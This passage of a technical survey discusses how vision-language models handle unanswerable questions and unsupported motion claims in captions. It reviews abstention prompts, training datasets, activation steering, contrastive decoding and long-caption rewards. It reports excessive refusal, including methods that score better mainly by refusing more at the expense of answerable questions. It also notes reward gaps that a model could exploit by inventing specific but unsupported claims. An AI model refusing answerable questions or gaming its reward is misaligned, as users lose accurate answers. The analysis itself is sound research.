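The instruction raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points, but the models still tried to answer 20% to 67% of the questions. Moving the instruction to the other side of the question changed whether a model refused in 14% to 24% of cases. No position was best for every model, so a developer would have to test the exact prompt on the model they plan to use.

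More refusals do not prove that a model has detected that evidence is missing. A vaguer instruction, to refuse any request that "should not be answered", raised refusals by 18 to 41 points without mentioning evidence. Extra text alone does not explain this increase, since an instruction to refuse harmful requests changed the rate by only −2 to +13 points. These rates are only for unanswerable questions, so they do not show how often the evidence instruction would make a model refuse a question that the frame does answer, such as whether a car's brake lights are lit.

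*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) is more pessimistic about prompts and concludes that models need training in when to abstain instead. It tested three leading VLMs on 2,079 items, using unanswerable questions made by altering answerable ones. With standard prompts, the models rarely abstained, and even simple rules based on their confidence did better. The models abstained when image or text evidence was missing, but tried to make sense of evidence that was degraded or contradictory. A clear photograph of a road may be even harder to recognise as insufficient, because nothing about it looks wrong.

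### Training a model to decline

Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certainly Uncertain*, built an early dataset for this purpose, with about 178,000 questions. The correct answer to roughly half of them is "I don't know". One of its five categories, "temporal", covers past and future events that the image cannot settle. GPT-4 wrote the roughly 24,200 questions in this category, one answerable and one unanswerable for each photograph, from a detailed caption.

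Chandu and colleagues classify temporal uncertainty as inherent unpredictability, which more information cannot remove. That fits a question like "Will the driver turn left?", but a few more frames would show whether the car is slowing down. A model trained to decline questions about the past and future might therefore still answer questions about present motion.

They also proposed a score that takes the model's confidence into account. An answer gets a mark *s* of 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then ask the model whether its answer is correct, and *P* is the probability it gives to "yes". The score is

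*s* × *P* if *s* is above 0, and −*P* if *s* is 0

If the correct answer is "I don't know", a model that answers "slowing down" with *P* = 0.9 gets −0.9, while one that answers "I don't know" with *P* = 0.6 gets 0.6. The penalty depends on the answer key, however. Suppose someone took the key from speed records and asked whether the camera car was moving. A model that always answered "moving" would be right in about 83% of nuScenes frames and would average

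0.83*P* − 0.17*P* = 0.66*P*

This is highest when *P* is 1, so the score would reward complete certainty in a guess. It discourages unsupported motion claims only if the answer key's writers mark those questions as unanswerable.

Training on the dataset made models much better at declining to answer, but its effect on ordinary questions depended on what else was in the training data. VQAv2, in the table, is a standard test of answering questions about pictures.

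| Model and training data | Accuracy on *Certainly Uncertain* (%) | VQAv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat, no further training | 63.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, uncertainty data only | 78.6 | 69.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, uncertainty and ordinary data | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary data only | 48.6 | 76.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, uncertainty data only | 78.3 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, uncertainty and ordinary data | 79.5 | 77.4 |

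LLaVA lost 27 points on VQAv2 when the uncertainty data replaced its ordinary instruction data. Some of that loss may come from unnecessary refusals and some from a lack of practice with ordinary questions. Mixing the two kinds of data removed the loss for both models. Both models are now old, but mixing the data is easy enough to try on any model.

Suresh and colleagues compared several training methods on newer models, using 10,000 examples. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, raised refusals of unanswerable questions to between 88% and 95% without any added instruction. None of the trained models refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in an image. Their scores on MMMU, a general test of questions with images, changed by −2.2 to +0.9 points, within the margin of error.

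That is only weak evidence against excessive refusal, because "Explain what is in the image" looks nothing like the questions the models had learned to refuse. It also doesn't show whether the training reduces unsupported claims in captions, because the researchers counted refusals, not unsupported claims in the descriptions. A model that declines to answer "Is the car ahead braking?" could still write "a car is braking ahead" when asked for a description.

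Training can also produce replies that both refuse and answer. For InternVL3-2B, these made up to 31% of replies after supervised fine-tuning and up to 33% after ORPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. An equivalent road caption would be "The frame does not show whether the car is moving, but it is slowing for the junction."

Researchers disagree about how to count a hedged reply. The SHEEP annotators did not mark hedged guesses as errors, but Suresh and colleagues count a hedged answer as an attempt to answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with physics questions about videos, does the same. Its judging prompt gives the example of a model that is not entirely sure but says that an object appears to go left. This rule is sensible for measuring abstention, but a developer who trained a captioner to maximise abstention under it would also discourage statements like "the pedestrian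 may step out", which hazard warnings need.

Models can also learn to decline for the wrong reason. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that an earlier dataset made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A classifier that saw only the image could identify the unanswerable items with over 99% accuracy. The paper's own benchmark uses unedited photographs with real gaps in the evidence and includes explanations of what is missing.

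A single photograph can be enough to answer "Are the brake lights lit?" but not "Is the car slowing down?", so motion examples don't require editing. However, if the answer to every question about slowing were "cannot tell", a model could learn to give that answer from the wording alone. Asking the same question about several frames in order, with the answer taken from a speed record, would prevent this. The five-frame samples that Winter and colleagues used to teach a model to report speed could provide these answerable examples.

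Some methods avoid retraining by changing the model's internal activations as it generates a reply. Suresh and colleagues calculated the average difference between activations before refusals and before answers, then added it to the model's activations. This raised refusals by 1 to 15 points, and no model refused any of 704 description requests. *Dr. No* (2026) reports that a similar method, which steers particular features of the model, did better than an abstention prompt on three sets of visual questions. The gains were largest where the question did not fit the image or none of the options was right. Those cases differ from questions that fit the image but cannot be answered from it.

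*Dr. No* also found that methods based on the model's uncertainty improved their overall score mainly by refusing more, which hurt performance on answerable questions. The score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of its parts is low. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 80% of answerable questions correctly and declines 10% of unanswerable ones has a harmonic mean of 18%. If both figures become 60%, the mean rises to 60%, although the model now gets a quarter fewer of the answerable questions right. That change could make the model less useful for a caption archive in which most questions are about visible things.

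### Why contrastive decoding needs more than one frame

Contrastive decoding, which Kong and colleagues used with reversed clips, also needs no training. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *SEASON*, designed a version that blurs the differences between frames instead of reversing their order. At each layer of the vision encoder, they mix every frame's features *h* with the average over all frames, *d*:

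mixed features = (1 − β)*h* + β*d*

They then calculate the score for each possible next word as

(1 + α) × score with the real video − α × score with the mixed video

As with reversed clips, the subtraction favours words that depend on real motion. The full method also subtracts scores for a version with added noise, and weights each comparison word by word. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and eight frames, it raised accuracy on one test of temporal hallucination from 59.0% to 77.7%. On a broader benchmark of invented events, the gain was smaller, from 63.3% to 66.0%.

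Like Kong and colleagues' method, this one has no effect on a single photograph. The photograph is its own average, so *d* equals *h*, both scores are the same, and the formula returns the original score. The rule for weighting the two comparisons also fails, because it depends on how the model divides its attention between frames, and a single frame gets all of it.

The comparison with a noisy image works on a photograph, and earlier methods used it to reduce mentions of invented objects, but it could easily make motion claims worse. If noise hides the lit brake lights, "braking" will probably score higher with the clear image than with the noisy one. Subtracting the noisy-image score will then favour "braking" further, even though the car may be standing still.

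### Where long captions go wrong

A simpler rule would be to keep captions short, on the theory that models invent more as they go on. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, tested where the errors occur. They split detailed human captions of 198 images into separate claims, and a language model checked which of these claims each generated caption supported or contradicted. They then divided each generated caption into four parts by sentence. A sentence that neither supported nor contradicted any claim counted as "generic". These are averages over six models, with more weight on finer details:

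| Part of the caption | Supported (%) | Contradicted (%) | Generic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 52.7 | 37.0 | 10.3 |
| Middle half | – | 47.1 | – |
| Last quarter | 33.3 | 38.6 | 28.1 |

Contradictions were most common in the middle of captions, where models add finer details. The end had more generic sentences, such as remarks about a calm atmosphere, and in three of the six models it had fewer contradictions than the beginning. Cutting off the end of a caption would remove many generic sentences but leave the part with the most contradictions. The high rate in the first quarter suggests that short captions would also contain contradictions, though some of these may come from mistakes in the human captions.

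The categories fit motion claims poorly. "The car is slowing down" would count as supported if the human captioner had made the same guess, contradicted if the human caption described the car as parked, and generic if the human caption did not mention the car's motion. Some of the additional generic sentences towards the end could be unsupported motion claims, but the figures do not separate these from filler or from correct details the human left out.

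Hu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-4B. The model wrote several captions for each image, and training favoured those with the highest reward. The reward had four parts:

- points for supported claims, minus points for contradicted ones
- extra points for supported details in the middle
- a penalty for generic sentences in the last quarter
- a penalty for exceeding a length limit based on how much the human caption contained

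In the last quarter, measured without the extra weight on details, supported sentences rose from 29.0% to 43.6%, and contradicted ones fell from 29.8% to 23.5%. A variant that only gave later content more weight produced fewer generic sentences there than the full method (30.7% compared with 32.9%) but more contradicted ones (29.1%). Pressure to be specific at the end can therefore lead a model to invent details.

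The full reward has a similar gap for motion. If the human caption does not mention whether a car is moving, "the silver car is slowing down" does not contradict it, so the first part of the reward does not penalise the claim. The penalty for generic sentences would probably not apply either, because the claim is specific. A model could learn to improve its reward by replacing "the scene is calm" with an unsupported motion claim. A penalty for claims that the image neither confirms nor rules out would close the gap, but it would need a judge that can recognise them.

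### What caution leaves out

The main objection to cautious captions is that they drop true and useful content. Hu and colleagues' results on one set of 400 images show how much content short captions can lose. The number of facts per caption is approximate because it is the average density multiplied by the average length. The last column combines accuracy and completeness.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Length (tokens) | Facts per 100 tokens | Facts per caption | DCScore-F1 |
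|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 257 | 5.46 | 14.0 | 0.507 |
| Fine-tuned on an existing caption dataset | 131 | 6.27 | 8.2 | 0.402 |
| Trained with the four-part reward | 412 | 3.43 | 14.1 | 0.526 |

The short captions had the highest density of facts but about 40% fewer facts in total. The reward-trained model wrote 60% more text than the original for roughly the same number of facts, although on a second set of images the total rose from about 12 to 14. Neither extreme is obviously better for a reader. CapMAS, however, nearly halved the length of captions without reducing how many questions a reader could answer from them.

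None of these measurements isolates motion. If the caption for every nuScenes frame included "we are driving", deleting the phrase would remove about 83 true statements about the ego vehicle for every 17 false ones. But readers would lose no information about any particular frame, because the phrase appears whether or not the vehicle is moving.

Leaving motion out of a caption loses information when the model's guess about motion varies with the picture. Linear probes could predict the ego vehicle's speed class from one frame well above chance, probably in part from the type of road and the traffic. A caption such as "the road ahead is clear, so the car is probably moving" keeps that information and shows the reader the evidence for it. For the hatchback, an equivalent caption is "its brake lights are lit, so it may be slowing or standing still". This is longer than "braking", but it keeps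 the warning and includes the possibility that matters most to a driver coming up behind, that the car has already stopped.
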